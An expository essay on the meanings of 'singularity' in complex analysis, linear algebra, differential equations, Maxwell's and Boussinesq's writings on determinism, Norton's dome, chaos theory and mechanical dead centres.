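# The word "singularity" in mathematics, systems theory, engineering and artificial intelligence

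## What mathematicians mean by a singularity

Mathematicians call a division by zero a singularity, engineers use the word for the position in which a linkage jams, and since 1958 some writers have applied it to a predicted turning point in human history. It is hard to judge whether these uses are related without some of the mathematics, where the word already has several precise meanings.

In mathematics a singularity, or singular point, is a point at which a function, an equation or a shape stops being well-behaved. The meaning of "well-behaved" depends on the object. A function should have a finite value that varies smoothly, a set of equations should have exactly one solution, and a curve should have a definite direction at each point. An object can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so calling a point singular tells the reader little unless the kind of failure is specified.

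### Singular points of functions

The standard example is the function 1/x at x = 0. Division by zero is undefined, so the function has no value there. As x approaches zero from the positive side, 1/x grows without limit, reaching 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. From the negative side, it decreases without limit. The function is defined and smooth at every other point.

Sometimes a function has no value at a point only because of the way it is written. The formula sin(x)/x gives zero divided by zero at x = 0, but its value is 0.99833 at x = 0.1 and 0.99998 at x = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as x approaches 0. This is because sin(x) equals x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, and dividing every term by x leaves 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …, which equals 1 at x = 0. Mathematicians call this a removable singularity because defining the function to be 1 at x = 0 removes it.

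Mathematicians classify the remaining cases by letting the variable be a complex number, z = a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Complex numbers fill a plane, so z can approach a singularity from any direction, not just from the left or right. A function is analytic (or holomorphic) in a region of the plane if it has a derivative at every point there. This condition is much stronger than it sounds, because every analytic function equals a power series near each point of the region.

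An isolated singular point z₀ is one with no other singular points close by. Near it, the function equals a Laurent series, a sum of powers of (z − z₀) that may include negative powers. *Essential singular point*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, classifies isolated singularities by the number of negative powers. The singularity is removable if there are none, a pole if there are finitely many, and essential if there are infinitely many. The function tends to infinity from every direction at a pole, as 1/z and 1/z² do at zero, whereas it approaches no single value, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity.

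A function that stays bounded near an isolated singular point can only have a removable singularity there. This rules out the corners and sudden jumps that functions of a real variable can have. Boundedness is one of the equivalent tests for a removable singularity given in NPTEL's *Zeros, Singularities, Residues*, a set of Indian university course notes.

The usual example of an essential singularity is exp(1/z) at z = 0, where exp is the exponential function. ProofWiki's *Laurent Expansion of Isolated Essential Singularity* gives the series as 1 + 1/z + 1/(2!z²) + …, which has infinitely many negative powers of z. The function's behaviour near zero depends on the direction of approach. It grows without bound along the positive numbers, from about 22,000 at z = 0.1 to about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at z = 0.01, and shrinks towards zero along the negative numbers. Its size is always 1 along the imaginary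 axis, where its value moves around a circle faster and faster as z approaches zero.

Émile Picard proved in 1879 that this behaviour is typical. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Picard theorem*, in any neighbourhood of an isolated essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For exp(1/z) the exception is 0, since an exponential is never zero. The function equals 1 whenever 1/z is a whole multiple of 2πi, which happens at z = 1/(2πi), 1/(4πi), 1/(6πi) and so on. These points lie at distances of about 0.159, 0.080 and 0.053 from zero, and any disc around zero contains infinitely many of them. A similar calculation works for 5 or −1,000.

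The word "essential" in this classification does not imply importance. Stanislaw Ulam, who applied the phrase "essential singularity" to human history in 1958, was a mathematician and would have known the technical sense. Picard's theorem is about irregularity, not uncertainty. The function exp(1/z) is extremely irregular near zero, but anyone can compute it to as many digits as they like at any point except zero.

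### Analytic continuation

The function 1/(1 − z) equals 1 + z + z² + z³ + … when the absolute value of z is less than 1. At z = −1.5 the series becomes 1 − 1.5 + 2.25 − 3.375 + …, which does not converge, although the formula gives 0.4. A mathematician who had only the series could still find this value by choosing a point inside the disc where the series converges, say −0.5, and writing a new power series centred there. The new series converges at every point less than 1.5 from its centre, including −1.5, where its value is 0.4.

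Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its first definition works, while keeping it analytic. This step can be repeated through a chain of overlapping discs, and according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Analytic continuation*, the result along any given path is unique. MathWorld, an online mathematical encyclopaedia, calls this uniqueness "rather amazing", because the values of a function in one region determine its values everywhere else.

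Following a function along two paths to the same point can, however, give different values if the paths pass on different sides of a singular point. The square root is the simplest case. If we start at z = 1 with the value 1 and follow the function once around zero, the value becomes −1, and a second circuit restores the 1. Mathematicians call zero a branch point of the square root. A function can be finite at a branch point, as the square root is at zero, where its value is 0.

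Continuation also gives a general definition that covers poles, essential singularities and branch points. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Singular point* defines a singular point of an analytic function as one that continuation along some path can approach but not reach. This definition rightly excludes removable singularities. If a power series converges only inside a finite disc, at least one singular point lies on the disc's edge.

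The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but its power series 1 − x² + x⁴ − … diverges once x exceeds 1. It diverges because the denominator is zero at the complex points z = i and z = −i, which are both at distance 1 from the origin. So a singular point affects calculations far away from it, and someone who knows all the coefficients of a series like this one can calculate the distance from the origin to the nearest singular point.

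Analytic continuation can usually go around an isolated singular point, but some functions have singularities that block every path. One example is the series z + z²/2 + z⁴/4 + z⁸/8 + …, in which the exponents double and the coefficients halve. Inside and on the circle of radius 1, its sum is continuous and never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so it never becomes infinite. Yet every point on the circle is singular, and the function cannot be continued beyond it. The circle is called a natural boundary, and it is perhaps the closest thing in complex analysis to a wall with nothing to know on the far side.

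Most of this theory dates from the nineteenth century. Leonhard Euler and Pierre-Simon Laplace had already used complex numbers as a trick to evaluate ordinary integrals. According to Christopher Hollings's Oxford lecture notes on the history of mathematics, Siméon Denis Poisson doubted in 1812 that the trick was legitimate, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy began working on the problem in 1814. Karl Weierstrass later developed analytic continuation while working on power series, according to ProofWiki's historical note on the subject.

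The first theorem about essential singularities was that, near such a point, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex value. This is weaker than Picard's theorem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Casorati-Sokhotskii-Weierstrass theorem* traces it to an 1859 book by Briot and Bouquet, who left it out of their next edition. Sokhotskii and Casorati both proved it in 1868, and Weierstrass stated it in 1876.

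The English term is a little older than these theorems. MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (S)* records "singular point" in an 1828 paper by George Green. In 1846 Benjamin Peirce used it for points of a curve with "any peculiarity as to curvature or discontinuity". "Singular" here has its everyday sense of odd or exceptional, which may be why the word spread so easily to largely unrelated objects.

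### Singular matrices and singular points of curves

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and a square one represents a rule that turns a list of inputs into an equally long list of outputs. The earliest use of "singular matrix" that MacTutor records is in a 1907 algebra textbook by Maxime Bôcher, who meant a square matrix whose determinant is zero. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc, and its absolute value is the factor by which the rule enlarges or shrinks areas. If the determinant is zero, the rule flattens the plane onto a line or a single point.

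The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has determinant 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. It is the coefficient matrix for equations such as x + 2y = 3 and 2x + 4y = 6. The second equation is twice the first, so there are infinitely many solutions, including (3, 0) and (1, 1). If the 6 were a 7, there would be none. Adding 2 to x and subtracting 1 from y changes neither left-hand side. Moving the input in that direction therefore leaves the output the same, so the input cannot be recovered from the output. This loss of independent directions is called degeneracy.

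A nearly singular matrix has a related defect. If the 4 is replaced by 4.001, the equations x + 2y = 3 and 2x + 4.001y = 6 have exactly one solution, (3, 0). But if the 6 should have been 6.001, the solution is (1, 1). An error of one part in six thousand has changed x by 2 and y by 1. We should therefore expect solutions to be sensitive to small errors near a degenerate case, although sensitivity and degeneracy are not the same thing.

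Curves can also have singular points. Suppose a curve consists of the points where some expression F(x, y) equals zero. The partial derivatives of F measure how fast it changes in the x and y directions, and together they normally determine the direction of the curve's tangent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines a singular point of the curve as one where both partial derivatives are zero, so they don't determine a tangent direction there.

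The family y² = x³ + ax² has a singular point at the origin for every value of a, and its character changes with a:

- With a = 1 the curve crosses itself at the origin and has two tangents there. This is a node.
- With a = 0 two branches run together into a sharp point, a cusp, where they share a tangent.
- With a = −1 the origin satisfies the equation but no other real point near it does, so it sits apart from the rest of the curve as an isolated point.

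A standard test for telling them apart is to multiply the second derivative of F in x by the second derivative in y and subtract the square of the mixed second derivative. A negative result means a node, a positive result means an isolated point, and zero leaves several possibilities, including a cusp. For this family the result is −4a.

Every quantity in these examples is finite. A point that moves along the cusp according to x = t², y = t³ has zero speed at the origin, which it reaches at t = 0, so it can reverse direction there without an abrupt change in velocity.

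Singular points are connected to singular matrices through rank, the number of independent directions a matrix contains. The two partial derivatives of F form a one-row matrix called a Jacobian, which relates small changes in inputs to small changes in outputs. At a singular point, its rank drops from one to zero. A curve in space takes two equations to describe, so its Jacobian has two rows, and a singular point is one where the rank falls below two.

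### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Time becomes relevant when the function is the solution of a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of a quantity in terms of its present value. We write x for the quantity and x′ for its rate of change.

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at the rate x′ = kx, where k is constant. Its percentage growth rate is constant, like that of money at fixed interest, and the solution is x(t) = x₀ exp(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and t is time. In the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, x′ = kx², so the percentage rate is kx, which rises as x rises.

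The hyperbolic equation is easy to solve by looking at 1/x. The rate of change of 1/x is −x′/x², which here is just −k. So 1/x falls in a straight line, from 1/x₀ at the start to 1/x₀ − kt at time t, and turning this upside down gives

x = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t).

Because 1/x decreases along a straight line, it must reach zero, which happens at t = 1/(k x₀). At that time, called the finite-time singularity, x becomes infinite.

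Let x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, measuring x in multiples of its starting value. Both quantities then start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic percentage rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 1,000% |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | no finite value |

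The exponential quantity doubles about every 6.9 years, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 10 years, so it doubles infinitely many times within a decade.

If x′ = kx^p, x reaches infinity at a finite date for any power p greater than 1, but never when p equals 1. The date may be distant. With the same k and x₀, a power of 1.1 postpones it to year 100. In growth models of technology, the predicted date can therefore depend on a small difference in an exponent. A rising percentage growth rate is not enough by itself to produce a singularity. If the rate grows exponentially with time, the quantity grows much faster than an exponential but is still finite at every date.

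The exponential function exp(z) has no singularity at any finite z. Its only singularity is at infinity, and it is essential, because replacing z by 1/z gives exp(1/z), which has an essential singularity at zero. Calling a process exponential and also saying that it is heading for a singularity on a particular date is therefore a contradiction, at least if both terms have their mathematical meanings.

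### Four kinds of failure

People who use the word "singularity" loosely tend to conflate four problems: blow-up, non-uniqueness, degeneracy and sensitivity. These sometimes occur together, but each can occur alone.

Blow-up means that a quantity grows without limit near a point or date, as in 1/x or hyperbolic growth. Degeneracy is the loss of independent directions, as in a singular matrix or at a cusp, and it need not involve time or infinity.

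Non-uniqueness means that the same equations and the same starting state allow more than one future. For example, if x′ = 2√x and x starts at zero, x may stay at zero for ever, or it may stay at zero until any time c and then grow as (t − c)². Both satisfy the equation at every moment. Neither the equation nor the starting state determines c. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that some writers extend the term "singular point" to starting data with more than one solution. This usage has an old precedent in the term "singular integral", which MacTutor credits to Joseph-Louis Lagrange and which means an exceptional solution outside an equation's general family, such as x = 0 here.

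Sensitivity means that a very small difference in the present state produces a large difference later. Under x′ = x, a quantity that starts at 0.001 reaches about 22 after ten units of time, and one that starts at −0.001 reaches about −22. Each has only one possible future and stays finite throughout. In the theory of differential equations, x = 0 is called a singular point of this equation because the quantity is at rest there. The same term applies to x = 0 under x′ = −x, where small differences die away, so it does not imply sensitivity.

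Only non-uniqueness and sensitivity have much to do with unpredictability. A blow-up is fully predictable until its date. Given the equation and the starting value, the hyperbolic formula yields both the date, year 10, and the value of x on any day before it. The equation x′ = kx² alone does not determine that year, and doubling the starting value moves it to year 5. Mathematicians call a singular point of this sort movable because its position depends on the initial data, from which it can be calculated. The date can also be found from the solution's power series about t = 0, which is 1 + 0.1t + 0.01t² + …. Each coefficient is a tenth of the one before, so the series converges only for t below 10.

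In practice nobody knows a starting value exactly, and blow-up makes the results somewhat sensitive to errors in it. If the true starting value was 1.01, the singularity comes only about 36 days earlier, but the value at year 9.9 is 10,100 instead of the 100 originally calculated. A forecaster could therefore predict the date well but greatly underestimate the quantity just before it.

The date of a singularity does not determine what happens afterwards, which can be uneventful. If an idealised ball is dropped and keeps 81% of its energy at each bounce, each flight between bounces lasts 90% as long as the one before. If the first full flight takes one second, all the flights together take ten seconds. The number of bounces per second goes to infinity as the ten seconds run out, and afterwards the ball lies still on the floor.

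For the growth equation, continuation around the pole gives a definite value of x = −10 at year 11, but a population cannot be negative. If x is a population, the equation presumably stopped describing it some time before year 10, but the equation contains no information about when.

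## Maxwell, Poincaré and points where small causes have large effects

On 11 February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read a paper on free will to the Eranus Club, an essay club in Cambridge. In it he took the word "singularity" from mathematics and used it for conditions in which a very small cause has a large effect, a sense that does not involve infinity. In the previous section's terms, this is sensitivity, although his definition requires something stronger.

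### Maxwell's essay of 1873

In his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, Maxwell asked whether progress in physics favours determinism, the doctrine that earlier conditions fix every later event. He thought that people who believed that it does had generalised from an unrepresentative part of physics. They took their examples from stable systems such as the planets, a point he credited to the physicist Balfour Stewart.

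Maxwell called a system stable if an infinitely small variation in its present state changes its state at a future time only by an infinitely small amount. He called it unstable if such a variation may bring about a finite difference in a finite time. Physicists cannot predict the future of an unstable system because they only ever know its present state approximately.

Maxwell then distinguished two maxims that sound alike. The first is that the same antecedents always have the same consequents. He accepted it but thought it of little use, because the same antecedents never recur. The second is that *like* antecedents have like consequents. Physicists depend on this one, since no experimenter can repeat an experiment exactly. It holds where a small error in the data causes only a small error in the result.

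Maxwell's first example of a small cause having a large effect came from optics. A ray of light that enters a biaxial crystal, such as aragonite, generally splits in two, and if the incoming ray turns slightly, so do the two rays it produces. But the crystal has two directions called ray-axes. If a ray inside the crystal runs almost along one of them, a small change in its direction turns the emerging ray through a large angle. A ray exactly along the axis comes out as a hollow cone of light, as William Rowan Hamilton had predicted in 1832. Maxwell attributed this behaviour to "a singularity in the properties of the ray-axis". The crystal has only two such axes among infinitely many directions, but he expected far more singularities in more complicated phenomena.

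In the other examples, a system stores energy that cannot turn into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to get it there bears no definite proportion to the energy released. A rock loosened by frost sits balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, a spark sets fire to a forest, a spore blights the potato crop, and a word starts a war. Maxwell also mentioned gun-cotton, an explosive whose behaviour chemists understood poorly. Since they could not locate its singular point, they sensibly looked for a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even with small irregularities in its manufacture and storage, instead of trying to predict when a batch would explode.

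Maxwell claimed that everything above a certain rank has singular points, and "the higher the rank, the more of them". He used "rank" to mean something like level of organisation, not the rank of a matrix. He supported this claim with a brief argument that cases of instability multiply very quickly as the number of variables increases. He added that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of singular states when they occur. Vernor Vinge expressed a similar idea much later when he compared the technological singularity to an avalanche that people might start with a nudge.

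Maxwell wrote that if physicists studied singularities and instabilities more, they might lose a prejudice in favour of determinism, which came from imagining the physics of the future as a magnified version of the physics of the past. He did not claim that the same state can have two futures, or that physics had shown the will to be free. He thought free will could have at most an infinitesimal range. In his comparison, people sometimes stand on a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation determines which valley they go down into. Instability is compatible both with the belief that the self sometimes causes this deviation and with the determinist view that earlier conditions always do.

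Maxwell thought people could often predict human conduct, because singular points are by nature isolated and take up no appreciable part of a life. They could use statistics to predict the behaviour of crowds, and those who knew a man of settled character could often predict what he would do.

### How much foresight better data buys

The previous section's example of sensitivity, x′ = x, can model the balanced rock, with x as its distance from the point of balance and time in seconds. A rock that starts at a small distance δ is at δ exp(t) after t seconds. If δ is 0.001, it reaches a distance of 1 after 6.9 seconds, and if δ is 0.000001, it takes 13.8 seconds. So each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of measuring the starting position lets us predict only 6.9 seconds further ahead.

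If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, an initial error δ reaches a tolerance a after a time (1/λ) ln(a/δ), where ln is the natural logarithm. This time is a prediction horizon, and it lengthens slowly as the data improve. Course notes from LA-CoNGA, a Latin American physics training programme, illustrate the formula with a tolerance of 10⁻³ and an initial error of 10⁻⁷. Reducing the initial error a millionfold, to 10⁻¹³, makes the useful forecast only 2.5 times as long. For a 15 cm pencil balanced on its point, λ is about 10 per second, so balancing it a thousand times more precisely delays the fall by about 0.7 seconds.

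Under Maxwell's definition, however, the equation x′ = x is stable, because an infinitely small variation never becomes finite in a finite time. By any given time the initial difference δ has grown by a fixed factor, so we can make the difference at that time as small as we like by choosing a small enough δ. The same is true of every equation that satisfies a condition Rudolf Lipschitz published in 1876. The condition requires a constant K such that the rates of change at any two points, F(x₁) and F(x₂), never differ by more than K times the distance between the points. Differences then grow no faster than exp(Kt).

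For continuous laws of motion, a state can meet Maxwell's definition of instability only if it has more than one possible future, which he had not claimed. Suppose that starting states closer and closer to some state S lead to futures that are all at least a fixed distance from the future of S at some later time. As long as nothing becomes infinite, some sequence of these futures converges, and its limit is also a possible future of S, so S has two futures.

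The crystal meets the definition's requirement of a finite difference, because the direction of the emerging ray jumps as the inner ray crosses the axis. But this example involves a discontinuous rule relating two directions, not a motion in time. In the examples of rocks and sparks, Maxwell presumably meant only that a variation too small to measure can have a large effect. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote of influences too small for a finite being to take into account.

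### Boussinesq's singular solutions

The equation x′ = 2√x, the previous section's example of non-uniqueness, has a family of solution curves that leave zero at different times. All of them touch the line x = 0, which is itself a solution. Mathematicians call such a line the envelope of the curves. A quantity moving along the envelope can leave it at any moment and still satisfy the equation.

In 1877 the French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq presented a memoir to the Académie des sciences that connected such equations with free will. According to *The Boussinesq Debate* (Mueller 2015), he wanted to reconcile science with his religious and philosophical views by showing that matter and motion do not account for everything. In a longer version of 1878, he compared a sudden change from a singular to an ordinary solution with the sudden release of energy in living things (Bordoni 2014, *Unexpected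 Convergence between Science and Philosophy*).

*The Norton dome and the nineteenth century foundations of determinism* (Van Strien, 2014) traces the problem to an 1806 paper by Siméon Denis Poisson. Poisson considered a particle at rest at r = 0 under an outward force proportional to r^a, with a between 0 and 1. The equation of motion allows the particle either to stay there or to leave. Poisson called this "a kind of paradox" and decided that the particle must stay, since no force acts on it at that point. Jean-Marie Duhamel reasoned in much the same way in 1845. Both assumed that only one solution could be right and that other considerations would identify it if the equation did not, so neither concluded that nature was indeterministic.

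Boussinesq thought that a "directive principle" made the choice without exerting any force. This principle could be free will in a person or an organising principle in an organism. Other writers of the period, including Maxwell and Kelvin, had located the influence of the will at unstable points, where a minute push is enough, but even a minute push would require the will to act physically on matter. Van Strien points out that the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond missed this difference in 1880, as did two historians in the 1980s who took Boussinesq for a forerunner of catastrophe theory.

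Maxwell accurately described non-uniqueness in a letter to Francis Galton on 26 February 1879, six years after he gave a definition of instability that required it. He wrote that Boussinesq "does the whole business by the theory of the singular solutions" of the equations of motion. When a system's path meets the envelope of all such paths, Maxwell explained, the system may continue on its path or follow the envelope. The forces are the same in both cases, so something "extra physical (but not extra natural)" has to determine which one it follows.

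Boussinesq's theory had serious difficulty explaining how often free acts occur. His preferred physical example was a pair of atoms, one of which could circle the other at a special distance for an indeterminate time and then move away. This required exact values of certain quantities, and he admitted that the chance of their arising spontaneously was extremely small, whereas free acts were supposed to happen all the time. He suggested that organisms prepare the right conditions and pass them on by heredity, and also that in nature an exact value is no different from one extremely close to it. But then an extremely small force is no different from none, and the theory loses its advantage over those based on instability. According to van Strien, he more or less conceded this in a footnote.

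The mathematician Joseph Bertrand instead argued in 1878 that the equations must be slightly wrong if they allowed two paths when nature could follow only one. He suggested that real forces might act in rapid, separate impulses, which the equations treat as a continuous pull.

### Norton's dome

The best-known modern example is a dome designed by a philosopher of physics, John Norton, who began with a textbook equation that violates the Lipschitz condition and worked backwards to a mechanical system. In the version described by Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, a point mass of one unit rests without friction on top of a dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the surface is (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pull of gravity along the surface is then √r, and Newton's second law gives

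r″ = √r,

where r″ is the mass's acceleration along the surface.

The mass can stay at r = 0 forever, or it can stay there until any time T and then slide off in any direction according to r = (t − T)⁴/144. Its acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, as required. Newton's laws do not determine T or the direction, or even assign probabilities to them. Boussinesq had studied a family of domes that includes this one, but he never showed directly that its equation has more than one solution.

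The mass can leave the top of the dome because it can also arrive there. If we push a mass up an ordinary rounded hill with exactly enough speed to reach the top, it slows down so much that it never gets there. On Norton's dome it arrives in a finite time and stops. On a frictionless surface, Newton's laws also permit the reverse of any motion they permit, so the mass can start from rest at the top and slide down. The Lipschitz condition fails because the ratio of √r to r grows without limit as r approaches 0. The ratio is 100 at r = 0.0001 and 10,000 at r = 0.00000001, so no constant K is large enough.

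The table compares how long an object takes to reach a distance of 1 from the balance point on the dome and under x′ = x. In both cases the object starts a small distance from that point, and on the dome it starts at rest.

| Initial distance | Time under x′ = x | Time on the dome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 s | 3.4 s |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.6 s | 3.46 s |
| 0 | never | 3.46 s, any longer time, or never |

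Better data therefore hardly improves predictions on the dome. Even someone who knows that the mass is exactly at the top and exactly at rest cannot say where it will be in four seconds. Maxwell's definition of instability requires this unpredictability even with exact data, and a rock on an ordinary hill does not meet that requirement.

Many critics have tried to exclude the dome from Newtonian physics. One objection is that the mass starts to move without a cause, contrary to Newton's first law. Norton replies that at time T both the force and the acceleration are zero, as the law requires. T is the last moment of rest, and there is no first moment of motion at which a cause would have to act. Another objection is that nobody could build such a dome, because a real surface would bend under the weight and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing a mass exactly at the top and exactly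 at rest. Norton agrees, but says he designed the dome to test Newton's theory, not to describe the world. Its curvature is infinite at the top, but textbooks routinely use tables with sharp edges, where even the slope is undefined.

*Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics* (Korolev, 2007) traces the odd solutions to the violation of the Lipschitz condition and argues that Newtonian mechanics should include the condition. Norton objects that the condition is sufficient for a unique future but not necessary, so adding it as a law might exclude harmless systems. Henrik Zinkernagel has revived a strategy close to Poisson's and Bertrand's. He argues that if time advances in small steps, and the force at each step causes the change of speed in the next, a mass at the top has no force on it and never moves.

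Norton's reply about the purpose of the dome seems right, and it limits what the example can establish. The dome shows that a theory can fail to determine the future even when every quantity in it stays finite, but it gives us little reason to expect such behaviour from actual rocks or brains.

### Poincaré's four singular points

Henri Poincaré used "singular point" in a different sense in an 1881 memoir on curves defined by differential equations. Suppose two quantities x and y change at rates X and Y, which depend on x and y. Each state is a point in a plane, and the point traces a curve with slope Y/X. The singular points are those where X and Y are both zero. The slope there is zero divided by zero, so the equations don't determine the curve's direction. Such a point is a state of rest, as in the previous section.

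Poincaré distinguished four simple types by the curves around them. A pendulum can illustrate all four, with x as its angle and y as its speed of rotation:

- Centre: a pendulum hanging without friction swings for ever, and its curves are closed loops around the point of rest.
- Focus: a little friction makes each swing smaller than the one before, so the curves spiral inwards.
- Node: in thick oil the pendulum creeps back to the vertical without swinging, and the curves run into the point without spiralling.
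- Saddle: near the upside-down position almost every curve approaches the point and then turns away. Only a few exceptional ones lead exactly to it.

Small differences between starting states die away at this focus and this node, stay small at the centre, and grow only at the saddle. A node or a focus can also be unstable, with the curves running outwards. At all four types of point, each starting state leads to exactly one future.

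In the 1880s Poincaré also showed that systems with only two such quantities behave fairly simply. If the motion stays within a limited region, it generally settles down to rest or to a repeating cycle. In 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, he found curves that cross one another infinitely often, in a grid so complicated that he did not attempt to draw it. He had found nothing like this in systems with two quantities, and the complexity extended beyond the neighbourhood of a few points of rest.

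Poincaré's later writing on chance, in *Science and Method* (1908), made sensitivity familiar to general readers. He suggested that we speak of chance when a cause too small to notice has a large, obvious effect. In his weather example, forecasters can see that a cyclone is going to form but not where, and a difference of a tenth of a degree at some arbitrary place determines which countries it destroys. A letter in Physics Today's *Early chaos theory* quotes the passage as evidence that Poincaré knew of the butterfly effect (sensitivity to initial conditions) half a century early. Poincaré thought that an observer whose measurements were precise and closely spaced enough could have foreseen the cyclone, so chance in this sense is compatible with determinism. The passage concerns unstable equilibrium and does not depend on his classification of singular points.

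### Catastrophe theory and chaos

Two later mathematical theories developed parts of this subject. René Thom's catastrophe theory, which became fashionable in the 1970s, deals with systems whose state jumps when outside conditions change gradually. Let x be the state of such a system and a and b the outside conditions, and suppose the system comes to rest where x³ + ax + b = 0.

With a fixed at −3, the state x starts at about 2.1 when b is −3 and falls smoothly to 1 as b rises slowly to 2. Just beyond that value, the rest state near 1 no longer exists, and x drops to about −2. Lowering b a little does not undo the change, because x stays on the lower branch until b reaches −2, where it jumps back to about 2.

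The jumps happen where the derivative of x³ + ax + b with respect to x is zero, so the singularity is a case of degeneracy. The values of a and b at which it occurs form the curve 4a³ + 27b² = 0, which has a cusp at the origin like the one in the previous section. All the quantities are finite, and anyone who knows the equation and can measure a and b can predict exactly when the jump will happen. A small cause has a large effect here because it moves an outside condition across a threshold, whereas what happens to the rock on the mountain depends on the rock's own starting position.

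Chaos theory is closer to Maxwell's concern with prediction. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from rounded numbers on a printout. The difference from the original run doubled about every four days, and by some point in the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. At that rate, starting from numbers a thousand times more accurate would have delayed the divergence by about 40 days.

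In 1963 Lorenz published a much simpler model of a fluid heated from below:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

The Lorenz system has three states of rest, one at the origin and two near x = y = ±8.5, z = 27, and these are its only singular points in Poincaré's sense. The system is also sensitive to small changes away from these points. Kaplan and Yorke (1979) treat the coefficient 28 as a variable, r, and report chaotic behaviour when r is above a critical value of about 24.74. Above that value, "all solutions are unstable" and almost all of them never repeat, although infinitely many repeating ones exist. Every starting state still has exactly one future, because the equations satisfy the Lipschitz condition in any bounded region and their solutions stay bounded.

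Maxwell's singular points are isolated moments in a life that is mostly predictable, whereas a chaotic system is sensitive almost all the time. Sensitivity is also only one ingredient of chaos. The definition in the LA-CoNGA notes also requires behaviour that never settles down or repeats, and Park (2025), in *Blindspots of Empiricism in the Discovery of Chaos Theory*, likewise notes that almost all the paths in a chaotic region are non-repeating. A rock that rolls into one of two valleys and stops there is sensitive at the start but not chaotic. Maxwell's 1873 paper contains only the sensitivity, so a Princeton University page of excerpts from it, under the title *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, is too generous in introducing it as containing "the essential ideas of modern chaos theory".

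### Singularities in societies and firms

Some writers on systems theory apply the word "singularity" to organisations, economies and evolution. They use it to mean a critical condition in which a small event has disproportionate and often irreversible effects on how a system develops. Much of this literature is German. Speakers at a 1985 conference in Halle discussed mutations as "productive singularities" and asked whether the origin of humans was a singular leap. In 1996 Hendrik Holzkämpfer published a book on managing singularities and chaos in industrial firms.

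It seems safer to call Maxwell an early user of this general systems sense than its founder, unless someone can show that later writers took it from him. One online encyclopaedia credits him with founding it and says that Poincaré developed his ideas, but its editors have marked the article as possibly containing original research, and the claim is only partly right. Maxwell did apply the same word to crystals, crop diseases and wars. But he read the essay to a private club, and it appeared in a biography of him in 1882, a year after Poincaré's classification. Poincaré was working on a mathematical question about states of rest, and "singular point" had been a standard term for decades.

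This sense of "singularity" is loose. It combines sensitivity with irreversibility, which can occur separately. A heavy hammer blow breaks a glass irreversibly, but the outcome is not sensitive, since a slightly different blow would also have broken it. An upside-down pendulum is extremely sensitive, but anyone can reverse its fall by lifting it back up. In the catastrophe model we can calculate the threshold, but people who call a moment in a firm's history a singularity usually do not say which quantities define the firm's state or how fast a small difference between two states would grow.

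Hindsight makes it even harder to tell which historical moments were sensitive to small causes. After a war breaks out, historians can often find a remark or an accident that seems to have started it, but they seldom count the similar ones that started nothing. Calling the moment sensitive means claiming that a slightly different remark would have led to a very different outcome. Lorenz could test such a claim by running his model again from a slightly different starting point, but historians cannot rerun events, and, as Maxwell observed, the same antecedents never recur.

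## Mechanisms that jam or lose a definite motion

In mechanical engineering, a singularity is a position in which a mechanism loses a motion it normally has or gains one its designer did not want. The mathematical problem is usually degeneracy, as in the singular matrices of the first section. Engineers dealt with such positions long before they called them singularities.

### Dead centres and change points

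In a steam engine, a piston turns a crank through a connecting rod. Twice in every turn, the rod and the crank lie in one straight line. The force in the rod then passes through the crank's axle and has no turning effect, however hard the steam pushes. Engineers call these positions dead centres. With a crank of 10 cm and a rod of 30 cm, a push of 1,000 newtons on the piston produces a torque of 100 newton-metres when the crank is at right angles to the piston's path, but only 2.3 newton-metres when the crank is one degree from dead centre.

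A flywheel's momentum carries a running engine past its dead centres, but a flywheel cannot start an engine that has stopped at one. Locomotive builders therefore used two cylinders with cranks a quarter turn apart, so that one piston has nearly its full leverage when the other has none.

If the crank drives the piston, as in a pump, the same position causes no trouble. The piston stops for an instant and reverses. Near dead centre the crank has a very large mechanical advantage. A torque of 100 newton-metres pushes the piston with 1,000 newtons when the crank is at right angles to the path and with about 43,000 newtons one degree from dead centre, as long as nothing bends. Some presses use this large force near dead centre. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux wrote in *Kinematics of Machinery* (English translation, 1876) that there is "an immense difference" between two otherwise identical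 mechanisms if different links drive them. He gave a four-link chain different symbols depending on whether its crank or its lever drives it.

The rods that couple a locomotive's wheels have a different problem, in that one wheel's motion does not always determine the other's. Two cranks of equal length, joined by a rod as long as the distance between their axles, form a parallelogram with the frame. The parallelogram flattens into a line twice per turn. From there, the second crank can turn the same way as the first or the opposite way, so that the rod crosses the line between the axles. Engineers call the flat position a change point.

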